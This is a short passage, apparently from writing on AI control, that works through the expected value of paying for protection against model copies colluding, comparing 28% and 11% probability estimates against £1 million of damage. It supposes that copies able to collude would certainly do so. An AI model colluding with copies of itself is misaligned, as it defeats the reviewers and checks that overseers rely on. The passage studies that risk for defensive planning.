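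A developer who overestimates a model's ability to collude may pay for unnecessary checks or give up a useful reviewer. Suppose that collusion would cause £1 million of damage, that copies able to collude would certainly do so, and that extra protection would prevent all of the damage. If there is a 28% chance that the copies can collude, the protection is worth up to £280,000. If the chance is 11%, it is worth up to £110,000. On either estimate, the developer should buy the protection if it costs £50,000 and look for something cheaper if it costs £400,000. Results on small models that moved the estimate from one figure to the other would change the decision only if the price were between £110,000 and £280,000.
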